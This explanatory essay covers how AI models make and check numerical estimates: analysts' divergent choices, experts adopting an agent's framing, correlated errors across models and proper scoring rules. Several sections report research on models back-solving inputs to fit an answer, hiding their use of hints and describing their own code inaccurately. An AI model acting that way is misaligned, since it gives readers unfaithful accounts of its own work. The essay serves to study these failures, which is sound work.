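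Instructions also changed the results. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, while others urged the model to search for supporting results. The share of valid runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the prompt that most strongly urged the model to find support than with the most sceptical prompt, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference. Human researchers disagree even without such pressure. When 29 teams studied the referee data in an earlier project, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not.

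Sometimes a single choice accounts for nearly all the disagreement between estimates. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked them to test six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The agents' estimates of the yearly change in trading volume had a median of 5.8%, but the middle half spanned 10.7 percentage points. Some agents had measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and this choice explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that had made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. The dollar value of trading can grow when a fund's price rises, even if the number of shares traded does not. Neither unit is wrong, but a reader who saw only "volume grew by 5.8% a year" could not tell which one the agent had used.

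For the gap between quoted buying and selling prices, one choice explained 88% of the variance, and for the effect of trades on prices, one explained 62%. For the other three hypotheses, the most influential choice explained only 14–21%.

Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the agents' disagreement. Showing them the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. The agents also tried a narrower range of approaches than human researchers had in a similar study, so the spread in their answers probably understated how much the answer depended on method.

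Both studies concern long data analyses. A quick coffee estimate has far fewer steps that can go wrong, but there is no dataset to check it against. If analysts working from the same records can reach different results because some use dollars and others use shares, quick estimates can easily differ because some count only coffee from cafés and others count all coffee bought away from home.

Gao and Xiao also used AI agents to carry out sensitivity analyses on ten published studies. One agent listed the reasonable alternatives at each step, and a second rejected the invalid ones. A third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked its work. This took hours and cost tens of dollars per study. Some conclusions held under every valid combination, but others depended on choices that the human authors had not discussed in the published articles.

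### When the reader accepts the model's choice

Readers can reject a stated assumption, but they may not do so. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a randomized study from Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with an AI agent on a realistic problem. The participants spent about an hour estimating what an advisory programme had achieved for a fictional farming cooperative, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the study. The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

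*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical decisions that each participant faced, each with two defensible options. Participants had to decide whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, whether to assess every farm in the cooperative or only those enrolled in the programme, which method of comparison to use, and whether to give larger producers more weight. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the participants did not know about the coin flip.

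Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the measure of success alone, Zhang and Coston report 92%. The agent also favoured either expanding or ending the programme in the final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The earlier choices seem to have mattered more. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

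Afterwards, the participants could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt that they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) contrasts this with the usual expectation that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

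Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error here, and the study can't show whether the specialists would have accepted a bad one. The sample was small, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that someone who reads "counting all coffee bought outside the home" may adopt that definition, even if they would have chosen another. Showing the alternative and its effect on the answer, as in "52 million, or about 16 million from cafés alone", would make the choice harder to overlook, although the study did not test this.

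### Why a list of assumptions can still mislead

A list of assumptions may be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code and written reports of 204 AI analyses of the referee data from the study by Bertran and colleagues. The reports alone were enough to recover about 64% of the decisions in the code, compared with about 53% for the human teams that had shared their code. Only 7–9% of decisions were not mentioned at all, so presumably many of the unrecovered ones were described too vaguely to identify. A coffee estimate has the same weakness if it mentions "typical consumption" without giving the assumed figure of two cups a week.

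Searching for the assumptions afterwards only partly solves the problem. Wu gave models the original request and the finished code, and asked them to list every design decision that the request had not required. The score, out of 1, combined the share of listed decisions that matched a reference list with the share of the reference list that the model found. The best set-up using freely available models scored 0.66. Coffee estimates are simpler than most programs, but a model listing its assumptions may have no code to inspect.

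A list may also misdescribe what the model did. When Zhang and Coston explained the setting in plain language, 131 of 1,619 responses from the older models (8.1%) contained a claim to predict the right quantity although the code or its description was wrong. One response was described as ranking children by their risk if they were not investigated, but its code trained a model on both investigated and uninvestigated cases. Only 2 of 1,350 responses from the newer models contained such a claim.

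For a quick estimate, the reader can check the arithmetic but not much more. If a model writes that half of a million residents each buy two cups a week, the yearly total should be 52 million, and any other figure is a mistake. A correct total doesn't prove that the model calculated it this way, because it may have started from a figure near 52 million and chosen inputs to fit, which is called back-solving.

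A complete and accurate list of assumptions can still hide the important ones among trivial ones. The coffee estimate assumes a 52-week year, a stable population and normal weather, but none of these would change the answer much. A different number of cups per buyer could halve or double it, and a different definition of a café could cut it by 70%.

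## Why top-down and bottom-up calculations by one model agree

To support its top-down estimate of 52 million cups, a model might add a bottom-up calculation, which starts from one unit and multiplies up by counts:

600 cafés × 240 cups a day × 360 days = 51.84 million cups a year

The two totals differ by only 0.3%. A match this close should make a reader more suspicious of the café estimate, even though it looks like strong confirmation because the calculations share no inputs except the length of a year. Users sometimes ask models to show such agreement. In Product on Purpose's *Discover Market Sizing*, a sample prompt for top-down and bottom-up estimates of the market for a book-recommendation service includes the instruction "show me where the two methods agree".

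### How far apart independent estimates should be

The top-down total had a 90% range of a factor of about 2.2 either way. Suppose that the bottom-up total is equally uncertain, that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the two errors are independent. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so each calculation's error has a standard deviation of

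σ = log 2.2 / 1.645 = 0.342 / 1.645 = 0.208

If both calculations aim at the same true total, the gap between their logarithms is the difference between their errors. The variances of independent errors add up, which gives the gap a standard deviation of

σ(gap) = √2 × 0.208 = 0.294

The actual gap is log(52 / 51.84) = 0.00134. The probability of a gap this small, in either direction, is the area under the bell curve between −0.00134 and +0.00134. That strip is so narrow that it is almost a rectangle, with a width of 0.00268 and a height of 0.399 / 0.294 = 1.36:

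P = 0.00268 × 1.36 = 0.0036

Independent calculations would therefore agree this closely only about 0.4% of the time. Half of such pairs would differ by a factor of 1.6 or more, as 52 million and 83 million do, and only about 11% would come within 10% of each other.

The 0.4% is the chance of a match this close if the calculations are independent, not the chance that they are independent. The match is evidence of dependence because it would be far more likely if the model had fitted the second calculation to the first. Its low probability under independence is not enough, since any gap is improbable if specified precisely enough. Suppose a reader initially gives fitting a 10% chance and expects fitted calculations to land this close half the time. The weights are then 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for fitting and 0.90 × 0.0036 = 0.0032 for independence, so the probability of fitting rises from 10% to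 94%. If fitted calculations landed this close only a tenth of the time, it would still rise to about 75%.

The two totals in the café example also match even though they measure different things. The bottom-up calculation counts only coffee from cafés, while the top-down total includes petrol stations and other outlets. The model put the cafés' part of the top-down total at only about 16 million cups. The bottom-up figure is more than three times that, so at least one input must be badly wrong.

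### What a second calculation adds

Someone who trusted both calculations might average their logarithms to get a better estimate. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the average has a standard deviation of

σ(average) = σ × √((1 + r) / 2)

The 90% factor falls from 2.2 to about 1.8 if the errors are independent, but hardly falls if their correlation is 0.9. The table uses the unrounded factor of 2.23 from the earlier calculation and assumes that both totals cover the same coffee.

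| | Combined 90% factor | 90% range, in cups | Median gap between the totals | Chance of a match within 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calculation | 2.2 | 23–116 million | – | – |
| Two, independent errors | 1.8 | 30–90 million | Factor of 1.6 | 0.4% |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.9 | 2.2 | 24–114 million | Factor of 1.16 | 1.1% |

A reader who wrongly assumes the two calculations are independent would rule out sales of 25 or 100 million cups, although neither calculation justifies this.

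The last column helps distinguish two reasons why a model's calculations might agree. The model may rely on the same mistaken beliefs in both, which at a correlation of 0.9 would typically bring the totals within about 16% of each other, but seldom within 0.3%. A match as close as 0.3% suggests back-solving, which means choosing inputs to fit a number the model already has.

### Working backwards from the first total

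Back-solving is easy here. Once a model has written 52 million and settled on 600 cafés and 360 days, only one input is left:

52,000,000 / (600 × 360) = 240.7 cups a day

Rounding gives 240. A guess of 200 would have produced a total of 43 million, and 250 would have produced 54 million. The 240 is not evidence by itself, since a café that sells 20 cups an hour for 12 hours also sells 240.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a model doing something similar. The researchers used a method that identifies concepts in a model's internal state and traces how they influence one another. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate, along with an incorrect hint that the final answer was 4. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that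 the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the written steps changed to reach the new number. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root and got the right answer whatever the hint was.

The 0.8 has the same role as the 240 cups. In both cases the model has no good way to find the value, but it can easily find one that makes the rest of the calculation work. The 0.8 comes from a single constructed example with an old model, so it shows that back-solving happens but not how often. Anthropic also cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

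A bottom-up calculation could look reasonable even if the model had chosen its inputs to reach 52 million. When Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions, the models' written reasoning did not always mention using them. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that models sometimes switched to the multiple-choice option that a hint favoured and justified it without mentioning the hint. Simple probes of the models' internal states could predict this before the models had written any reasoning.

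### Why telling the model to ignore its answer may not work

An obvious remedy is to ask for a fresh calculation that ignores the first total. The evidence on this is discouraging. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a small Qwen model questions together with finished answers and asked it to write the reasoning that led from one to the other. Developers use this technique to produce training examples. The researchers wanted to know how much the visible answer shaped the reasoning, so they measured how much easier it made each token to predict:

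average of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it strongly favours one. A large difference means the answer is influencing the text.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made the reasoning share fewer words with the answer, but the answer's measured influence increased. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it. The influence decreased when the model first wrote an outline of the steps without values, such as "calculate the ratio", and then filled in the reasoning. For the café estimate, this would mean writing "cafés × cups per café × days" before putting in numbers. However, the model could still see the answer throughout, and the task, unlike a request for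 a second estimate, explicitly asked for reasoning that led to that answer.

A model may also favour an answer it has not yet written. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured the initial beliefs of three small models by the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice options before any reasoning. When a model started with a strong preference, its written reasoning tended to be shorter, to focus on explaining one answer, and to give fewer reasons for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the original choice. Written reasoning improved accuracy more on mathematics than on common-sense questions, which depend more on what a model recalls. An estimate of coffee sales needs both calculation and recall, since the model writes out the multiplication but takes the inputs from memory. Asking for the bottom-up calculation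 first would therefore not guarantee that the inputs were independent of a total the model already favoured.

### The pull of any number in view

A number can influence a model's estimate even if the model does not adjust its calculation to match it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In people, even an arbitrary number can pull later estimates towards it. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found the effect in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and reported that hints consistently biased the stronger models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that numbers in the prompt also shifted the probabilities six freely downloadable models gave to possible answers, though the size of the shift varied widely between models.

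Newer models seem harder to influence with an irrelevant number. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models on 50 factual questions with numerical answers. Before each question, the prompt contained either a number 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. In one version of the test, the prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index compares the answers on a logarithmic scale:

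index = (log answer after high anchor − log answer after low anchor) / (log high anchor − log low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors did. The small model Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.95. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so Qwen3-8B's answers typically differed by a factor of almost 2.2, even though the anchors were supposedly random. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices.

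These results are less reassuring for café sales than they may appear. A preliminary check found that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew the answers to too many of the questions, and an anchor is unlikely to shift an answer the model knows. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when they were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them. A model should have low confidence about the city's coffee sales, because nobody has measured them. Its own first total is also a much more persuasive anchor than a random number. Jhang notes that anchoring persisted in earlier GPT models even when the prompt told them to ignore the number.

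The size of the effect also depends on how researchers test for it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 versions of an anchoring test to show how researchers' choices can produce conflicting conclusions. The versions differ in the model, the question, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt introduces it and how outliers are treated.

Jhang also asked the model for five weighted estimates in one response. The model generates each estimate from text that includes the earlier ones, so Jhang describes the five as interdependent. A top-down and a bottom-up calculation in one answer are interdependent in the same way.

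### Errors that every attempt shares

Putting the two calculations in separate conversations would prevent the model from working backwards from the first total, but both would still rely on the same training. Unrepresentative training text could inflate both the share of residents who buy coffee out and the number of cafés, making both totals too high.

Fortuna and Bertalanič provide the most detailed measurements of this kind of shared error. Their 15 models gave 2.51 million answers to the Fermi problems, with each model answering each question about 350 times. They write the error of answer k to question j, measured in orders of magnitude, as

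e(j, k) = μ + c(j) + u(j, k)

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c(j) is the additional error shared by all its answers to question j, and u(j, k) is the remaining error in a single answer. Suppose a city's true café sales are 15 million cups and a model gives answers of 50, 52 and 54 million. The errors are about 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 orders of magnitude. Their common part is 0.54, and the individual parts are no larger than 0.02. Averaging the answers removes the individual parts and leaves an estimate about 3.5 times too high.

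If A is the variance of the shared part across questions and B is the average variance among answers to the same question, the shared proportion is

ρ = A / (A + B)

For the median model, ρ was 0.906. Only about 9% of the variance came from differences among answers to the same question, and this is the only part that asking again can reduce. The effective number of independent answers among N attempts is

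N(effective) = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Thirty attempts are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones, and two are worth about 1.05. If top-down and bottom-up calculations shared errors to the same extent, the second calculation would add very little. The experiment used repeated answers to the same prompt, so 0.906 is only a rough guide to how much two methods would share errors.

Combining the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced the average error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. The reduction would have been 74–79% if each model's answers had been scattered evenly around the truth on every question. The copies answered separately, and their errors were almost uncorrelated once the researchers removed the shared part, so the answers varied independently around a wrong value.

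Letting copies of the model debate made them agree more but barely changed the error they shared. In teams of five, each copy saw the others' answers and revised its own over two further rounds. The middle half of a team's answers typically spanned a factor of about 1.6 before the debate and 1.03 after it, a fall of 93% on the logarithmic scale. The variance of the shared error changed by a median of 0.9%. The whole process reduced error by 2.1% compared with a single answer and generated fifteen times as much text. In a second run of the experiment, a copy that revised its answer without seeing any others improved at least as much.

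The prompt in that second run also told the copies that consensus was not the goal and that they should change an answer only to fix a specific mistake, but disagreement still fell by 78%. A software fault had misreported some answers to the other copies, but excluding the affected teams did not change the conclusions about teams made up of copies of one model.

Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and the median model switched from one to the other at about 2 million. This pattern explained a median of 17% of the shared error. Even after the researchers removed it, different models' average errors on each question were still correlated at 0.60–0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not identify the cause, which could be similar training text or features of the questions. Mistakes in the answer key contributed little.

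The one clear exception was a team of thirty copies of gpt-oss-20b, which reduced its error by 21.7% on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. The shared proportion there was only 0.19, so averaging could remove much more of the error. Repeating an estimate can help a great deal when a model's answers scatter widely around roughly the right value.

### When the factors come first

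The study's usual prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, so any factors the model listed could only justify a number it had already given. In the "calculator" version, which is directly relevant to calculations like those in the café example, the model listed the factors and a program multiplied them. This should have helped if arithmetic mistakes were the main problem.

Instead, the average error of the combined answers grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Supplying a list of general reference values, such as the world's population and the density of water, made the combined answers even worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the models chose poor factors, and that multiplying several bad guesses can produce a larger error than one bad guess at the total.

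This is indirect evidence of back-solving in ordinary answers. The listed factors produced worse totals when they weren't tied to an answer, so when a neat calculation follows an answer, its total may be reasonable only because the factors were fitted to that answer. But the researchers did not check how often the factors in ordinary answers multiplied to the stated number, and the calculator prompt also differed in other ways.

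Changing the method may reduce shared error slightly. In one experiment, each model in a mixed group of five received a different prompt template, such as one that compared the unknown with a familiar quantity or one that set upper and lower bounds. This lowered the combined error by 4.6%, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

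The researchers also prompted models to reason top-down or bottom-up. Each model kept the same instruction throughout, so the results cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. In a smaller test with one model and 150 questions, they altered the internal states of different copies to encourage contrasting approaches, including top-down and bottom-up. This changed the answers but did not reduce the combined error.

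All 15 models were small or medium-sized by current standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers also limited the length of responses and turned off the "thinking" modes that let some of these models reason at length before answering. Frontier models know more and can check their work, so their shared error may be much smaller in absolute terms. It could still make up most of the remaining error, because when a model nearly always gives the same answer, there is little variation to average out.

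No published study seems to have measured how often a frontier model's top-down and bottom-up calculations agree within a single answer, or how accurate the estimates are when they do. The reasons to distrust the café match therefore come from the arithmetic and from experiments with related tasks.

### Asking a different model

A second model may repeat the first model's errors, even if it has a different developer and perhaps different training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where many questions had ten options, they chose the same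 wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is

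p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two independent models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%, or five times as often.

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. In one set of tests that read the models' judgements from their internal states, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families. False agreement also depended on how often the models made errors, so a less similar model was not necessarily a better check. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

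Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error in numerical estimates by 6.6% compared with the average for teams of copies of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they examined was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Someone with one strong model and several weaker ones would have done about as well, or better, using only the strong one.

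### What a real cross-check needs

Most importantly, the two calculations need to use different data. Separate conversations prevent back-solving, but the thirty copies had those and still made the same errors. For coffee sales, the top-down calculation could use a survey of how often residents visit cafés, and the bottom-up calculation could use the city's register of businesses and till records from a sample of cafés. Both sources could be wrong, but probably for different reasons. Residents may misremember their habits, and the cafés that share their records may be unusually busy.

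Two documents can rely on the same source. If an industry website calculated its average sales per café by dividing a national total by the number of cafés, and the model's figure for cups per resident comes from the same national total, any mistake in that total will affect both calculations. Ruling this out requires tracing each input to its origin. Fortuna and Bertalanič list looking up a specific reference value for each factor as a promising option, but they did not test whether it reduces shared error.

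The calculations should also take place in separate contexts, so that the model can't see either total while it works on the other. Given the results on hidden answers and anchors, this is safer than telling the model to disregard an earlier total. But both contexts need the same definition of the quantity, including whether petrol stations count and where the city ends.

A model should fix and write down the inputs to each calculation before it compares the totals. Otherwise, if the totals are 52 million and 30 million, it can raise the cups per café from 140 to 240 to make them agree and label the change a correction. Some corrections are legitimate, such as fixing a daily figure entered as weekly. The answer can then give both the original and the corrected total, with the reason for the change.

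The answer should report the gap between the two totals. If each calculation has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of the true value, and the errors are independent, the totals should differ by less than a factor of about 3 nine times out of ten. Totals of 30 and 52 million are therefore compatible and don't need to be adjusted to match. A larger gap suggests that an input is badly wrong, that the ranges are too narrow, or that the calculations measure different things.

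A large gap between the two estimates can reveal that they cover different things. In another example from Product on Purpose's *Discover Market Sizing*, the top-down and bottom-up estimates of the market for a fictional company's inventory-forecasting software differ by about a factor of ten. The top-down figure covers online retailers' spending on all kinds of subscription software, while the bottom-up figure covers only forecasting. In the café example, a bottom-up total of 15 million cups would have differed from the top-down total of 52 million by a factor of 3.5, and a reader who asked why might have discovered that the top-down total included the petrol stations.

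## How stated ranges are scored

Comparing two totals can expose a bad input, but checking whether a model's 90% ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time requires questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the ranges. The simplest score is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true answer, but a model can get perfect coverage with ranges that give no information about the answers.

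### Why coverage is not enough

A model that answers "between zero and infinity" to every question about a positive quantity has 100% coverage. It can hit 90% exactly by giving that answer to nine questions out of ten and an obviously wrong range to the tenth. Its coverage then looks ideal, although none of its ranges has a 90% chance of being right.

Checking the average width as well would catch this trick, but not subtler ones. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) compares three ways of setting a 95% range, using 100,000 simulated forecasts of a quantity that was much easier to predict at some times than at others.

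| How the forecaster sets the range | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the uncertainty at the time | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Uses the same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Minimises the average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The method that minimised width had the right coverage and the narrowest ranges, but it did this by shrinking the range to a single point whenever the quantity was hardest to predict, which is when a reader most needs a range. The method that matched its ranges to the uncertainty has the better score in the last column.

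### The interval score

The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, is the width of the range plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. For a range from l to u, a true value y and a stated probability of 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or

(u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u,

and just u − l if the range contains y. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20, so each cup by which the range misses costs as much as 20 cups of extra width. The multiplier is only 4 for a 50% range but 200 for a 99% range, because a miss is worse when the forecaster claimed to be nearly certain.

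Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend averaging the width and the two penalties separately as well as together. This can show whether a forecaster loses points for ranges that are too wide, too low or too high.

On its ordinary scale, the interval score gives large quantities too much weight. The range of 23 to 116 million cups has a width of 93 million, while a range of 5% to 50% for the share of residents who buy coffee out has a width of 0.45. In an average of the two scores, the second would count for nothing. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore replace every number with its logarithm. The score becomes

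(ln u − ln l) + (2/α) × (ln l − ln y) if y is below l, or

(ln u − ln l) + (2/α) × (ln y − ln u) if y is above u.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Base-10 logarithms would divide every score by about 2.3 and leave the rankings unchanged.

If the city's true sales are 150 million cups, the range of 23 to 116 million scores ln(116/23) = 1.62 for its width plus 20 × ln(150/116) = 5.14 for the miss, a total of about 6.8. The table compares this range with a much narrower one.

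| Stated 90% range | Score if the truth is 52 million | Score if the truth is 150 million |
|---|---|---|
| 23–116 million | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 50–54 million | 0.08 | 20.5 |

Lower scores are better, so the narrow range scores better by about 1.5 points if the truth is 52 million and worse by almost 14 if it is 150 million. If these were the only two possibilities, 52 million would need a probability of at least 90% for the narrow range to have the better average score.

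The logarithmic version works only for positive quantities. A lower bound of zero makes the range infinitely wide on a logarithmic scale, so a question whose answer might be zero, such as the number of deaths in an accident, needs a different scale.

### Why the honest range scores best

The interval score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. To see why, suppose a model is wondering whether to raise its upper bound, u. Raising ln u by a small step δ makes the range wider by δ whatever happens. If the true value lies above u, the step also cuts the penalty by 20δ. The expected change in the score is therefore

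δ − 20δ × P(Y > u),

where P(Y > u) is the probability that the model gives to values above the bound. If that probability is 8%, the change is −0.6δ, and the model should raise the bound. If it is 2%, the change is +0.6δ, and the model should lower it. The two effects balance at 5%. The same reasoning puts 5% below the lower bound, which leaves 90% inside the range. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, prove the general result for the logarithmic version, with α/2 on each side.

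A range with a 1% chance that the true value is below it and a 9% chance that it is above has a 90% chance of containing the true value, but its expected score is worse than that of a range with 5% on each side. A fair prompt should therefore ask for bounds that leave 5% on each side. An honest range can still score badly. A range of 50 to 54 million for sales scores 20.5 if the truth is 150 million, even if it accurately reflects the model's uncertainty.

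Some scores that look sensible reward forecasters for misstating their uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs differed too little given their errors. The researchers multiplied the spread of the forecasts by various factors to find which gave the best average score over 16,015 cases. Under four proper scores, the best factors were between 1.6 and 2.4. Under another score, the probability that the forecast gave to pressures within one millibar of the true one, the best factor was 0.02, which removes nearly all the uncertainty.

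That score is improper because a forecaster does best by putting all the probability around the most likely value. A test that rewarded a model for the probability it placed within a factor of two of the true coffee sales would have the same flaw. According to Bracher and colleagues, an American flu-forecasting competition used a score of this kind until its 2018/2019 edition.

### Scoring one bound or a whole distribution

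The quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores one bound at a time. A quantile at level τ is a value that the truth should fall below with probability τ, so the bounds of a 90% range are the quantiles at 5% and 95%. The loss for a quantile q is

τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q, or

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

If the upper bound is 116 million cups and the true value is 150 million, the loss is 0.95 × 34 = 32.3 million cups. If the true value is 52 million, the bound is further off, but the loss is only 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 million cups, because an upper bound is meant to be above the true value most of the time. Adding the losses for the two bounds and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score on the ordinary scale.

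A model can also state a full probability distribution, which gives a probability for every possible range. The usual score for this is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler. If F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values of x or less, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

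The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the true value y is x or less and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum, over every possible threshold x, of the squared difference between this term and the forecast probability that the true value is x or less.

For a point estimate m and true value y, the CRPS is the absolute error, |m − y|. The forecast puts all its probability on m, so F(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at m, while the outcome's step function jumps at y. The two functions differ by 1 between m and y and are equal everywhere else, so the integral of their squared difference is |m − y|.

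A single number and a distribution can be scored on the same scale. One model's distribution for café sales was 15 million cups (30% probability), 35 million (15%), 45 million (25%), 55 million (25%) and 65 million (5%). Its best single answer under absolute error was the median, 45 million.

| True sales | CRPS for "45 million" | CRPS for the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 30 million | 13.75 million |
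| 45 million | 0 | 4.75 million |
| Average, by the model's own probabilities | 14 million | 9.25 million |

Under CRPS, the model can therefore expect to do a third better by revealing its doubts.

Few answers include a full distribution, but a handful of ranges can stand in for one. Bracher and colleagues describe the weighted interval score for COVID-19 forecasts, which came as a median, m, and 11 ranges with probabilities from 10% to 98%. With K ranges, it is

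(½ × |y − m| + the sum of (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ) / (K + ½)

With many evenly spaced ranges, this comes very close to the CRPS.

Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. In one of Bracher and colleagues' examples, one forecast has an average of 60 cases, another has an average of 80 and a narrower spread, and the true number is 190. The forecast centred on 60 does slightly better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability of the exact outcome, because its wider spread gives 190 a higher probability. The forecast centred on 80 does better on the weighted interval score because its quantiles are closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues argue that distance matters more to someone planning hospital beds, and the same is probably true of someone planning a café. Either score is defensible, but researchers should choose one before they see the results.

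### Enough questions, and the same ones

A measured coverage figure has its own uncertainty. If a model's true coverage is p and the test has n separate questions, the standard error of the measured figure is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true coverage.

| True coverage | Margin with 100 questions | Margin with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±5.9 points | ±1.9 points |
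| 60% | ±9.6 points | ±3.0 points |

A hundred questions are enough to identify a model whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, but too few to distinguish 88% coverage from 92%. Even large tests become small when researchers divide them by subject. Qin and Andriushchenko's QuantSightBench has 1,000 questions, but only 55 are about education, so a calibrated model's measured coverage on that subject has a margin of error of about 8 points.

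The usual error bars are also unreliable for very small groups. If all 15 ranges in a group contain the truth, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, and so does the bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times. The Wilson interval instead includes every true coverage that would make the observed result unsurprising, which here is about 80% to 100%. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no results contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 items, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

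All these margins assume that the questions are independent. One mistaken belief may cause errors on a hundred questions about obesity in different countries, and those questions then provide much less evidence about calibration than a hundred independent ones would.

Scores are also comparable only if the models answer the same questions. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, gave models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. At the lowest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-Reasoner ran out of space for its reasoning and gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%. At the highest setting, it answered every question, and its median error was 24.2%. The low setting looked four times as accurate largely because the model had answered only the easier questions.

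Errors can also cancel out in an overall figure. If a model's 90% ranges contain the true answer for 99% of small quantities and 81% of large ones, coverage averages 90% when the groups are the same size, but the model is badly calibrated on both. Reporting results by magnitude and subject would reveal this. However, grouping questions by their true answers introduces a bias. The highest group includes more cases in which the truth turned out surprisingly high, so even a calibrated model will miss more often there. Grouping by the model's own estimate avoids this bias, which should be small anyway when the ranges are much narrower than the groups.

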